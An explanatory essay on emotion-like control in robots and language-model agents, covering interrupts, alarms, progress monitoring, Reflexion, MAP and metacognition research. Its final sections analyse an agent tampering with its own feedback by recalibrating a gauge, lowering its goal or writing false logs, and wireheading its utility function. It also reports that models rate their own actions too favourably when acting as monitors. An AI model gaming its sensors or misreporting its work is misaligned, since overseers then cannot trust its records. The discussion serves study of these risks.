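Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) to answer the complaint that computer models of thought had no emotions and pursued one goal at a time. He assumed that the brain works mostly serially, handling only a few familiar items in a tenth of a second. Such a system can still serve many goals by queuing them and working on each until it succeeds, gets a good enough result, or runs out of time or methods.

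A queue is enough if the goals together need only a small part of the available time and each is added early enough. Suppose the warehouse robot adds charging to its queue when its battery will last another 30 minutes and the charger is five minutes away. It can safely finish a 20-minute job first. But if a forklift will hit the robot in four seconds, the robot has to interrupt its delivery to get out of the way.

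The robot therefore needs an interrupt. Some process has to check for urgent needs almost continuously, either in parallel with the main task or by taking very frequent turns on the same processor. It must also be able to suspend the main task so that the robot can deal with the urgent need and then resume or abandon the task. Simon names three sources of urgent needs: events in the surroundings, the body's supplies running low, and associations in memory. For the robot, these could be a forklift, a nearly flat battery, and a memory of leaving a parcel in front of a fire exit.

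Simon identified emotion with this mechanism and thought that it usually helps, as when a trained soldier hears approaching aircraft and takes cover. It becomes harmful when a stimulus keeps interrupting the agent's response to it. The robot will never get out of an aisle if backing out takes five seconds and an alarm makes it start again every three. Practice reduces the need for interruption, so a skilled cyclist can talk while attending to the road, whereas a beginner has to keep breaking off the conversation.

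### Three layers and an alarm

The philosopher Aaron Sloman makes the interrupt part of a larger design in H-CogAff, his proposed architecture for the adult human mind. *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion* (Sloman, 2001) describes three layers that run at the same time. The reactive layer links conditions directly to responses, as when the robot brakes for an obstacle. The deliberative layer predicts the results of possible actions, so it can compare routes. The meta-management layer monitors, evaluates and partly controls the agent's own thinking.

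An alarm mechanism receives signals from all over the architecture and can redirect all of it at once. It only matches patterns, which makes it fast but, in Sloman's word, "stupid". It makes mistakes, though training can reduce them.

Suppose the robot is planning the order of six deliveries when a forklift comes round the corner. Its sensors detect something large approaching fast, and the alarm mechanism matches this pattern before any other process has identified the object. The alarm brakes the wheels, suspends the planner, and triggers a new motive to get clear of the aisle.

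The deliberative layer can process only a few motives at a time, so an attention filter blocks any whose insistence, a quick estimate of importance and urgency, is below a threshold. The motive to get clear passes the filter. The threshold then rises, which blocks a reminder that the charger is free. *Mental Perturbance* (Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska, 2020) gives the similar example of a hungry agent that is under attack and may not notice its motive to approach food. The deliberative layer chooses a free aisle, and the robot drives into it.

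The meta-management layer can then restart the planner and check whether the alarm was justified. If the "forklift" was a reflection in a window, this check could give the alarm mechanism an example it needs to learn to distinguish reflections from real forklifts.

A crude alarm can be good enough because a needless stop does little harm. If a stop delays the robot by five seconds and a collision delays it by an hour, the alarm is worth having under the earlier rule for monitors when more than one stop in 721 prevents a collision.

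Sloman classifies emotions by the layer they depend on. Being startled needs only the reactive layer and its alarm. Apprehension needs the deliberative layer, because the agent has to imagine what might go wrong. Infatuation and humiliation involve losing control of one's attention, so they need the meta-management layer, which provides some of that control. Ortony, Norman and Revelle divide the mind differently, with a middle level for well-learned routines, but they also have the lowest level interrupt the higher ones.

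### Perturbance

Luc Beaudoin coined the term perturbance in 1994 for this loss of control. Beaudoin and colleagues define it as a state in which insistent motives or alarms distract or otherwise influence an agent's executive processes, such as planning and deciding, and its reflective processes can't easily suppress that influence. Sloman later called the same state a tertiary emotion.

Suppose the filter lets through any motive with an insistence above 0.6. The robot decides to put off charging until the ten o'clock lorry has left, but its low battery still produces the charging motive every second, with an insistence of 0.7. If the planner takes 0.3 seconds to dismiss it each time, it uses 30 percent of its time on a decision the robot has already made. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would stop this, but would also block a warning at 0.75 that a pallet is about to fall. The filter can't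 weigh each motive carefully, because its purpose is to limit that work.

Sloman and Monica Croucher argued in 1981 that perturbance can arise as an unintended side effect in any robot with many motives, limited resources and a fast-changing environment. They compared it to thrashing, in which a computer with too many tasks spends more time moving data in and out of memory than doing useful work.

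Unlike Simon's interrupt, an insistent motive may leave the current task running but take up part of the agent's capacity, or make its thinking slower or more careful. A motive can be insistent without being important or urgent, like a tune stuck in someone's head. Grief can produce perturbance for months. A designer would therefore build the alarm and the filter, and test the agent for perturbance as a fault.

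### Feedback on the speed of progress

Carver and Scheier add a second feedback loop to the one that compares an agent's state with its goal. The second loop measures how fast the gap is closing and compares this with an expected speed. In their theory, people feel the result as emotion. They feel good when progress is faster than expected, bad when it is slower, and neutral when it matches. Someone can therefore feel good while far from a goal or bad while close to it.

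*Cybernetic Control Processes and the Self-Regulation of Behavior* sets out two unusual predictions of the theory. The first is that both approaching and avoiding something can bring good or bad feelings, so a person escaping a threat may feel relief or fear depending on how quickly it recedes. The second is that good feelings should lead people to coast, reducing their effort.

Muraven's agent also uses an expected speed to judge when to try another route. Suppose the robot has an hour to load 60 parcels, but its gripper is losing suction.

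| Minutes passed | Loaded in last ten minutes | Still to load | Parcels per minute | Parcels per minute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 46 | 1.4 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 14 | 32 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 12 | 20 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 8 | 12 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 5 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

After 50 minutes, the robot has seven parcels left and is three ahead of a steady pace of one a minute. A loop that senses only the gap would register the smallest one so far. But at 0.5 parcels a minute, the robot will load only five more in the remaining ten minutes and leave two behind. The second loop detects this shortfall. If a new gripper takes two minutes to fit and restores the original speed, the robot can load all seven with three minutes to spare.

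The timing of the warning depends on the expected speed. With a fixed standard of one parcel a minute, the warning would come after 40 minutes, when 0.8 parcels a minute was still fast enough. That would be a false alarm if the gripper got no worse, but in this example it does get worse, so the earlier warning would give the robot ten more minutes to fix the problem.

Coasting on one goal frees an agent's time for its other goals. *On the mechanics of goal striving* (Thürmer, Scheier and Carver) describes experiments in which people who made better progress than they needed on one goal then did worse on it and better on an alternative. One experiment found that their feelings helped cause the shift. The robot could likewise stop after 20 minutes to charge for ten. At 1.4 parcels a minute, it would still finish about seven minutes early. But if the gripper then failed as in the table, the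 robot would leave seven parcels behind instead of two.

### Changing how the agent thinks

Emotions can also keep affecting a person's thinking after the events that caused them have ended. MAMID, a cognitive architecture by Eva Hudlicka, models this by letting emotions and personality traits change the settings of its modules for attention, interpretation and choosing goals. Anxiety, for instance, can make a module handle less at once and prioritize threats. If the robot normally considered eight observations at a time, an anxious version might consider four, with threats first. It would respond to a forklift sooner but might miss a notice that its lorry had moved to another bay.

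Hudlicka built MAMID to model how people differ, including how stress impairs their decisions. A simulation that makes human-like mistakes serves that purpose, but it doesn't show that the same changes would improve a robot.

Scheutz, in *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, describes a simpler mood that is meant to help. The robot keeps two numbers between 0 and 1: P rises with each success and N with each failure, and both fade over time. A failure raises N by a fraction i of its remaining distance to 1:

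N(next) = N + (1 − N) × i

If an action has benefit b, cost c and estimated chance of success p, the robot calculates its utility as

u = (1 + P² − N²) × p × b − c

and acts only if the result is positive. Suppose the robot wants to ask a worker for directions, with p = 0.5, b = 10 and c = 2, but the hall is too noisy for it to understand the answer. If P is 0 and N doesn't fade between attempts, the robot gives up after 2 failures when i is 0.6, after 5 when i is 0.3, and after 15 when i is 0.1. Any of this pessimism that remains later will make it give up sooner next time.

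This mood has a weakness because it combines unrelated events. Dropping a parcel also raises N, which makes the robot less willing to ask for directions. Scheutz therefore treats the mood as a substitute for better records when an agent has none. Here, the robot could easily keep a separate tally for asking directions. If the tally starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, the estimated chance of success after n failures is 1/(n + 2). The robot would then give up after three failures, when the utility reaches zero, and dropped parcels would have no effect.

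### Do good decisions need emotion?

The neurologist Antonio Damasio made a much stronger claim in 1994. According to Sloman, Damasio concluded that intelligence requires emotion after observing that certain damage to the frontal lobes impairs both people's emotions and their ability to manage their lives.

In *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, Sloman (2004) replies that two abilities can depend on the same mechanism without either requiring the other. The damage may have impaired the control of attention, which both planning and some emotions need. Similarly, Sloman's earlier paper points out that a fault that let a computer run only one program at a time would end both thrashing and multitasking, but this would not show that multitasking requires thrashing.

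Sloman is right that Damasio's conclusion doesn't follow from the brain damage alone, but it could still be true for another reason. Damasio also proposed that gut feelings quickly mark options as good or bad, so people don't have to work through all of them. Sloman accepts that agents need shortcuts when there are too many options to examine, but points out that a program can select promising ones by recognising patterns, without any emotion.

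The dispute also depends on what counts as an emotion. If every preference counts, Damasio's claim is trivially true, because an agent without preferences has no basis for choosing. Under a narrower definition that includes only states in which one process disrupts another, emotions can interfere with sensible decisions. Sloman still accepts that some emotions are useful, such as aggression in an animal defending its nest. Researchers could test Damasio's claim more directly in an artificial agent than in patients, by removing an emotion-like signal while leaving attention control intact.

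### Tests in running agents

Programs can do all three jobs with signals that nobody would call emotions. EPAM, an early model of how people memorise nonsense syllables, could interrupt its learning when a new syllable appeared, and Simon cites it as a simple case of his mechanism. Ordinary computers similarly suspend a process to handle a key press. These examples show that interrupts work, but they don't measure how much Sloman's alarm and filter would improve an agent. In 2001, Sloman wrote that a system with all the mechanisms of H-CogAff was still a long way off.

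The Q-learner that Anderson and colleagues tested came close to using the other two signals. One of its triggers, a drop in average reward, resembles the check on speed of progress. Adding this trigger and another for long waits barely improved on the simple monitor. Matching the response to how serious the surprises were, which resembles a change in how the agent thinks, helped more.

Scheutz and colleagues tested emotion-like adjustments more directly, although these changed how agents moved rather than how they thought. Their simulated agents searched for food, competed for it and reproduced, and the researchers counted the survivors after many generations. Under many conditions, the agents evolved circuits that worked like hunger and thirst, attracting them more strongly to food or water when their supply ran low. They also evolved fear-like circuits that steered them away from other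 agents or obstacles, but not anger-like ones.

In a later simulation, some agents used a tally of their past wins and losses to decide whether to give way in a conflict over food. More of these agents survived than of any other type, including agents with mood-like tendencies such as general anxiety or a readiness to fight.

Scheutz argues that fair comparisons should divide performance by the resources used, because emotion-like control may need fewer of them. But on this measure, a robot that loads half the parcels with a tenth of the computing would score five times as high as one that loads them all, even though it leaves half the parcels behind. Most of the experiments also measured resource use only as a rough total, so they can't show how much computing the emotion-like circuits save.

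## How well do agents built on language models regulate themselves?

A language model continues a piece of text using billions of numbers, called weights, set during training. It has no built-in battery loop, alarm or store of intentions. When an agent built on such a model checks its progress or drops a failing plan, it does so because of habits the model acquired in training, the reasoning it writes down as it works, or the scaffold around the model.

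Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) say in *Agentic Large Language Models* that the scaffold, which they call a harness, writes the prompts, processes the answers, calls tools and keeps track of the agent's state. It also repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the agent finishes its task.

Suppose the warehouse robot now uses a language model as its planner, and its owner wants it never to start a trip that would take its charge below 15 percent. This rule could sit in any of three places:

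| Place | How the rule works there | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training has made the model likely to compare the charge with the length of the trip | It is only a tendency, and the robot can't change it during a shift |
| Written reasoning | The model writes "22 percent, the trip uses 10, so charge first" before giving a command | The model may skip this step, or write it and then give a different command |
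| Scaffold | Code reads the gauge and blocks the command | The code covers only the cases a programmer foresaw |

Only the scaffold applies the rule every time. The experiments on goal drift and set points in earlier sections relied mostly on the weights and the written text to apply it.

Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, describe the usual agent as a model in a loop with planning, memory, tools and control flow, which determines which call to make next, when to retry and when to stop. They argue that current frameworks usually lack a further layer that monitors the whole run. Without it, an agent may combine its tools well but fail to detect when the combination becomes unreliable. Loops that reflect and retry come closest to such a layer, but they usually revise one answer and leave the rest of the run unregulated.

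### Acting, checking, revising and stopping

The best-known loop of this kind is Reflexion. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) tested it on AlfWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, such as finding a tomato and chilling it in the fridge. The model, GPT-3, alternates written thoughts with commands, a method called ReAct.

An evaluator then checks the attempt. In one version, the evaluator is a simple rule in the scaffold. The attempt fails if the agent repeats an action and gets the same response more than three times in a row, or takes more than 30 actions.

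After a failure, the model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. In one common mistake, the agent acted as if it held an object it had never picked up, so a useful reflection might be "take the tomato before going to the fridge". The scaffold stores the last three reflections, resets the household and adds the reflections to the prompt for the next attempt. The loop stops when the evaluator accepts an attempt. The model's weights don't change, so everything the agent learns is in the stored text.

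Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks. An agent that retried without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

The tests made self-correction easier than it would be in a warehouse, because the agent could start a task over, while a robot that has crushed a parcel can't undo the damage. The agent also received reliable information from outside. AlfWorld signals when a task is complete, and in a second test, on 100 questions about Wikipedia articles, the agent learned after each attempt whether its answer was right. When the model had the relevant passages, it first got 39 percent of the questions wrong, and Reflexion raised its accuracy by 14 percent. Shinn and colleagues point out that the agent never saw the correct answers, but knowing which answers are wrong is still a great help, because the agent can leave the others alone.

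The stopping rule also depends on the evaluator. Let p be the chance that an attempt is good, a the share of good attempts that the evaluator accepts, and b the share of bad ones that it accepts. If every attempt has the same chance of being good, the share of accepted attempts that are good is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If an agent retries until its own check accepts an answer, the benefit depends on how well the check rejects wrong answers. When half of the agent's attempts are correct and the check accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, 82 percent of the accepted answers are correct, so retrying helps a lot. If the check also accepts 90 percent of wrong answers, only 50 percent of the accepted answers are correct, and retrying achieves nothing unless the agent's reflections make later attempts better.

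The design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that runs the same loop and stores at most three reflections, but its evaluator scores the record after every action rather than only at the end of the attempt.

### A planner with separate modules

Reflexion finds mistakes only after making them, so it can't check a plan in advance. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) presents an agent that can, the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP). A later version of the paper appeared in Nature Communications in 2025 as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*. The design responds to a weakness in language models. When they planned routes through a building, they often went between rooms that had no connecting door, yet they could identify the same steps as invalid when asked about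 them separately.

MAP therefore gives each job to a separate copy of the model with its own instructions, usually with two or three worked examples. If the robot used MAP to plan a trip to the charger, the modules would do the following:

| Module | Its job on the way to the charger |
|---|---|
| Task decomposer | Set a subgoal, such as reaching the end of aisle 3 |
| Actor | Propose two possible moves |
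| Monitor | Reject any move that breaks a rule, and explain why |
| Predictor | Describe where each move would leave the robot |
| Evaluator | Estimate how many more moves the subgoal would take |
| Orchestrator | Decide whether the robot has reached the subgoal |

In its standard form, the planner looks two moves ahead, picks the more promising first move and repeats the process. It outputs the plan only when the orchestrator judges that the plan reaches the final goal or when the plan reaches a maximum length.

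Mondal and colleagues tested MAP with GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. The table shows the percentage of problems GPT-4 solved with a plain request, with the best of the other methods they tried, and with MAP. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They presented this famous puzzle as numbers in lists so that GPT-4 couldn't recognise it.

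| Task | Plain request | Best other method | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, three disks | 11 | 50 | 74 |
| Tower of Hanoi, four disks | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| Shortest route of four steps | 20 | 50 | 95 |
| New route after a door closes | 54 | 69 | 85 |
| New route after rewards change | 31 | 54 | 48 |
| Deliveries by truck and plane | 7 | 17 | 24 |

MAP did best on every task in the table except the one with changed rewards. It also made no illegal moves in the Tower of Hanoi, even with four disks, although its examples had only three.

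Mondal and colleagues removed MAP's modules one at a time and reran the three-disk puzzles to find out which modules mattered. MAP solved 50 percent of the puzzles without the task decomposer, 32 percent without the search, and 27 percent without the monitor. Without the monitor, 31 percent of its moves were illegal. GPT-4 with no modules, given two worked examples, solved 46 percent, more than MAP did without its search or without its monitor.

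Mondal and colleagues conclude that a separate monitoring process is important, but their test supports only having some kind of check. They removed the check altogether, and didn't compare a separate monitor with an actor told to check its own moves, or with a few lines of code that check moves against the rules.

In one run, MAP failed on six of 24 puzzles. In all six, it made moves that brought it no closer to the subgoal, and in five it returned to an earlier position. The monitor correctly checked each move against the rules in this run, which was its only job. No module compared the current position with earlier ones, which a scaffold could do by keeping a list of them.

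The extra modules also use a lot of computing. MAP needed an average of 43 calls to the model and about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of input for each three-disk puzzle, although the puzzles it solved needed only 4.4 moves on average. MAP also helped a smaller model, Llama3-70B, which solved 50 percent of these puzzles with it and at most 29 percent without it. Models have improved so much since then that we can't tell from these figures how much the modules would add today.

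### Which older mechanisms run in current agents

MAP takes its modules from neuroscience and reinforcement learning. Fan and Lan examined how far language-model agents have also adopted mechanisms from older cognitive architectures. They compared ten of these architectures with eight general frameworks and 42 specialised systems, using work available by 26 July 2026. They rated each mechanism from 0, for a similar idea, to 4, for a control rule that changes with experience. Reflexion gets a 4 because its failures change how it behaves later.

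| Older mechanism | What some current systems do | What no reviewed system does |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in ACT-R | Learn from results what to store and retrieve | Use one rule to weigh a memory's retrieval time against its value for action |
| Impasses in Soar | Choose a recovery action by the type of error | Solve the problem in a protected workspace and turn the solution into a rule |
| Metacognitive cycle in MIDCA | Redesign the agent's workflow between trials | Let a diagnosis replace the method during a run |
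| Uncertainty in Sigma | Ask for help or stop when unsure | Carry one calibrated estimate through memory, planning, action and stopping |

The gap in the MIDCA row matters most for self-regulation. Suppose the robot's model plans routes by guessing distances, and its deliveries keep arriving late. Systems such as ADAS and AFlow could use the record of one shift to design a better workflow for the next. But none of the reviewed systems could identify the guessing as the problem during the shift and switch to a proper route planner for the rest of it. MIDCA replaced a failing planner during a run in 2016, though only in simulation.

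One recent system, GraSP, comes close to self-regulation. It checks every step of a plan, tries a limited number of repairs, and then either makes a new plan or falls back on ReAct. GraSP can therefore change its method during a run, but it does so because the repairs have run out, which doesn't require diagnosing what was wrong with the method.

Fan and Lan suggest that such gaps arise partly because different teams build the memory, the tools and the scheduler separately, so a monitor in one part can't control the others. Another reason they suggest is that agents store plans and lessons as ordinary sentences, whose effect depends on how the model interprets them the next time. A rule in Soar, by contrast, has fixed conditions and a fixed action.

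The ratings are provisional because only one person assigned them. Fan and Lan planned for the second author to redo all the high ratings without seeing the originals. Each rating also describes the best system they found, so a 4 doesn't mean the mechanism is common or that it improves performance. The gaps are equally tentative, because one overlooked system could close any of them.

### How to measure monitoring

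An agent that asks for help when unsure needs a reliable estimate of how likely it is to be right. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to measure how well language models make this estimate. It distinguishes calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its actual success rate, from metacognitive sensitivity, or how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

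Suppose the robot's model judges from camera images whether each of 100 aisles is blocked, and gets 80 right. If it reports 80 percent confidence every time, its calibration is perfect but its sensitivity is zero, so the robot can't tell which 20 answers to check. If it instead reports 60 percent for every right answer and 40 percent for every wrong one, its calibration is poor, but the robot can catch every mistake by checking the answers at 40 percent.

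Sensitivity is hard to compare between models, because it tends to rise with performance on the task itself. Psychologists deal with this by measuring both on the same scale. The first measure, d′ ("d prime"), shows how well the answers distinguish two kinds of case:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose the model judges 1,000 aisles, half of them blocked. It correctly calls about 84 percent of the blocked aisles blocked, and wrongly calls about 16 percent of the clear ones blocked. Its d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2, and it gets 841 aisles right and 159 wrong.

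The second measure, meta-d′, comes from the confidence ratings. An ideal observer bases its confidence on all the evidence behind its answers. If such an observer had a d′ of 2 and gave high confidence ratings to 500 of its 841 right answers, it would give them to only 23 of its 159 wrong ones. Suppose the robot's model also gives high ratings to 500 right answers, but to 57 wrong ones. That is 59 percent of its right answers and 36 percent of its wrong ones, as we would expect from an ideal observer with a d′ of only 1. The model's meta-d′ is therefore 1, and the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.5.

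A ratio of 1 means the model's confidence reflects all the evidence behind its answers. A lower ratio means some of that evidence is lost, and a higher one means the confidence also reflects additional information. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Cacioli in which ranking models by this ratio gave exactly the opposite order to ranking them by AUROC, a common measure of sensitivity that doesn't adjust for performance on the task.

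The ratio usually requires questions with a fixed set of answers, and researchers have not yet extended it to open-ended questions. This seriously limits its use for agents, which rarely choose between two options.

### What the measurements found

Dai asked leading models, including GPT-5.2 from December 2025, to rate their confidence numerically. According to Liu and colleagues, the ratios ranged from about 0.62 to 0.92. The rating scale caused part of the loss. On a scale from 0 to 100, more than three-quarters of the ratings fell on three values, and a scale from 0 to 20 gave better ratios.

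Wang and colleagues instead calculated confidence from the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next words. They found ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 in open models with fewer than nine billion weights. The two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models have information about their own reliability that their reported confidence doesn't reflect.

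Other studies in the review tested how well models judge and use their own abilities. Barkan and colleagues found that leading models could predict better than chance whether they would succeed at a task. Their predictions didn't improve as they became more familiar with the task, and reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, did no better than others. Cash and colleagues found that models, unlike people, had trouble adjusting their confidence after seeing how well they had done. An agent with this weakness could fail at a task repeatedly and still be just as confident about the next attempt.

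More reasoning doesn't necessarily improve self-regulation. Sha and colleagues found that long written reasoning improved models' answers but made their confidence less informative. They tested only tasks that involve manipulating digits. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, could not track the length of its own reasoning.

Language models have improved in at least one respect. GPT-5, from August 2025, could report how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision about as well as people can, while GPT-4o, from 2024, could not. But training doesn't always help, and it can distort what a model reports about itself. In Cacioli's study, the version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions had a slightly lower ratio than the version without that training, especially on science questions.

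The larger problem is that models often don't use the signals they have about their own reliability when choosing what to do. In Nelson and Narens's terms, they have monitoring without control. Upreti and colleagues found this with MIRROR, a test of 16 models from eight laboratories. The models also failed to predict how well they would do on tasks that combined several skills.

A scaffold can sometimes use these signals for the model. Liu and colleagues describe one program that reads a model's internal activity and improves its decisions about when to use a tool. Another detects signs of reflection in the written reasoning and stops the model once it has done enough, which shortened the reasoning by almost 35 percent with little loss of accuracy.

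GPT-5.2 is the newest model named in these results. Laboratories have since released much stronger models, so the figures may not apply to agents companies were using in late 2026.

### Revising without outside feedback

Even an agent that suspects an error may not be able to correct it. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models revised their reasoning poorly without external feedback on whether an answer was right. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) cites later studies that attribute this to difficulty detecting and locating errors.

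A small calculation shows why the outside signal matters so much. Let p be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that a revision fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. An agent that revises everything gains only if

(1 − p) × f > p × s

Suppose f is 20 percent and s is 10 percent. The table shows how many of 100 answers end up right:

| Right at first | After revising everything | After revising only the wrong answers |
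|---|---|---|
| 60 | 62 | 68 |
| 80 | 76 | 84 |

The second agent needs a signal that shows which answers are wrong, as Reflexion had in the Wikipedia test. Without one, revision becomes riskier as the model improves, because more of its original answers are already right and could be made wrong. Revision also seems risky for small models. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Advani in which reasoning models with fewer than about seven to nine billion weights corrected some errors when told to reflect, but also introduced new ones.

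Larger reasoning models often revise their work without any request from the scaffold. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the example texts that developers use to train models. The typical example had none in the ordinary collections, but in two large collections written by reasoning models, it had 30 in one and 170 in the other. Some developers also reward the model during training when a program confirms its answer. The model then still gets outside feedback, but before the run instead of during it.

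A model can write "wait" without checking its work. Liu and colleagues report that reflection often has little effect on a reasoning model's confidence and can reinforce an error. For the robot's owner, the number of wrong routes the model corrects is better evidence than how often it writes "let me check".

### Missing one's own errors

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because nothing prompts it to use that knowledge. To separate these explanations, Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. For example, when the user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, a model explained that the answer is 2, but when the same statement was in its own reply, it ended the reply there.

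Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Tsui found that 14 open models without special training in reasoning were, on average, 64.5 percent less likely to reach the right answer when an error was their own than when it was the user's. A model with a gap, or blind spot, of 65 percent might reach the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is the user's but in only 28 when it is its own. The errors ranged from simple slips to faulty steps in longer calculations. Two commercial models also had blind spots, of 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 (2025).

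Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average, so the models could correct most of these errors once prompted. Training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced it by 76 percent. A scaffold could add the word automatically, but with most commercial models, outside software can't write part of the reply. Every answer in the benchmark contains an error, so it can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

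The blind spot matters much less for errors that models make on their own. When Tsui presented such errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. Inserted errors are often ones the model would never have made, so it can easily recognise them in someone else's text. A model's own errors are more likely to come from something it doesn't know or has misunderstood, and attributing them to someone else doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

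*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) examines why producing a word makes a model less able to detect an error in it. Tsui's main test can't show why, because the models didn't produce the errors, which were inserted into the part of the conversation reserved for the models' own words.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested whether ten leading models rate their own actions differently from actions produced elsewhere, using tasks such as approving code changes and judging whether an action on a computer was safe. The models often rated an action more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier output than when it appeared in a neutral prompt. The bias was strongest for actions they had just generated, and weak or absent for actions written by people or other models. Developers who test a monitor on a fixed set of other systems' actions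 will therefore overestimate how well it judges its own actions.

These two studies measure different things, though they seem to disagree about whether inserted text is enough to cause the problem. Tsui tested whether models would start a correction without being asked to check anything. *Self-Attribution Bias* required its models to give a rating, so they couldn't skip the check but could still rate too generously.

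Both results suggest that a scaffold should check each proposed action by asking in a new conversation whether it is right. MAP's monitor already works this way, since it receives the actor's moves as input. Tsui's figures for natural errors suggest that this check will still miss most of a model's mistakes. If the robot's model has misread the floor plan, a second copy of the model given the same plan will probably misread it too, whereas a marker on the next shelf can show that the robot is in the wrong aisle.

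## What happens when an agent can alter its own goals or feedback?

A shelf marker is a good check on the robot's position partly because the robot can't move it. Other feedback is easier for it to alter. Suppose the warehouse robot's software can recalibrate its battery gauge. The charge is 65 percent and the target is 80, so the measured error is 15 points. The robot can remove that error by charging for 15 minutes, or by adding 15 to every gauge reading, which takes less than a second.

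The simple battery loop would never recalibrate its own gauge, because it can only drive to the charger and stay there. But an agent that searches for any action that reduces the error may find the recalibration. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, reward comes from getting closer to the set points, so charging and recalibrating would both earn a reward of 15 if the agent calculates its reward from the gauge. Their proof that such an agent minimises its total deviation would then apply only to the deviation it senses.

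### Goal, sensor and record

The robot could also lower its target to 65, or leave the loop alone and write false figures in its log.

| What the robot changes | Target | Reading | Error | Logged error | True charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 65 | 15 | 15 | 65 |
| The goal | 65 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| The sensor | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| The record | 80 | 65 | 15 | 0 | 65 |

None of these changes adds charge, but they do different kinds of damage. Lowering the target leaves the reading accurate, so the robot can still refuse a trip that is too long, which it can't do with an altered gauge. Suppose its charge must never drop below 15 percent, and the altered gauge reads 80 percent when the true charge is 65. A trip that uses 60 points looks safe because the reading would end at 20, but the true charge would end at 5.

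A false log doesn't stop the battery loop from working, and the robot may well still charge. The problem comes later, when an engineer uses the log to look for faults or a learning program infers from it that delaying charging is harmless.

Banning all such changes would be too strict, because self-regulation includes revising goals. For example, 65 percent may be a sensible charge target on a quiet night. Gauges also drift and need correcting. If the target is 80 and the gauge reads 80 when the true charge is 70, the robot should recalibrate the gauge, even though this raises the measured error from 0 to 10. An agent that only minimises the measured error would avoid this recalibration, but would make a harmful one if it lowered the error.

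### Judging a change of goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent that can rewrite its own goals would choose to do so. In the paper's model, the goal is a utility function u, which scores each step from 0 to 1 based on everything that has happened so far. Each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the utility function it will have from the next step on. Each step's score counts for γ times as much as the previous step's.

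The agent picks the action with the highest expected total utility. That total depends on which utility function scores each future step and on which policy (rule for choosing actions) the agent expects to follow later. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its present function and assumes it will keep its present policy, no matter what it changes about itself. A realistic agent also uses its present function, but expects a new goal to change its policy.

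Suppose the robot's utility for each hour is the share of parcels it delivers on time, normally 0.8, and γ is 0.9. If it keeps this goal, its total is 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. It could instead adopt a function that always returns 1. It would still deliver parcels for the current hour, but after that it would have no reason to, so we assume it parks. In the table, E is the expected value, V is the value of all later steps, and Vₜ is that value as scored by the present function.

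| Agent | Value of an action | Keep the goal | Adopt "always 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)] | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | E[uₜ + γVₜ(π)] | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | E[uₜ + γVₜ(πₜ₊₁)] | 8 | 0.8 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that any hedonistic agent does best by changing its utility function to one that always returns 1, since no function can score higher. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug letting it set its utility to 1, after which it has no reason to win.

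The ignorant robot has no preference about whether its goal changes, so it may change the goal by accident. Everitt and colleagues compare this to damage such as a Mars rover running into a rock and breaking its computer. To keep its goal safe, an agent must therefore predict how a change would affect its later behaviour, as well as judge the results by its present utility function.

The realistic robot keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by its original utility function. At each step, a new policy that acted worse after some possible observation would have lower expected total utility than the old one, so an optimal agent would not adopt it. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to compute the same decisions faster. Hibbard had already shown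 in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. The later proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

These results apply to ideal agents that always find the best action. A real robot could misjudge the effects of a change and damage its goal even when it has good reason to keep it.

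### What a stable goal leaves exposed

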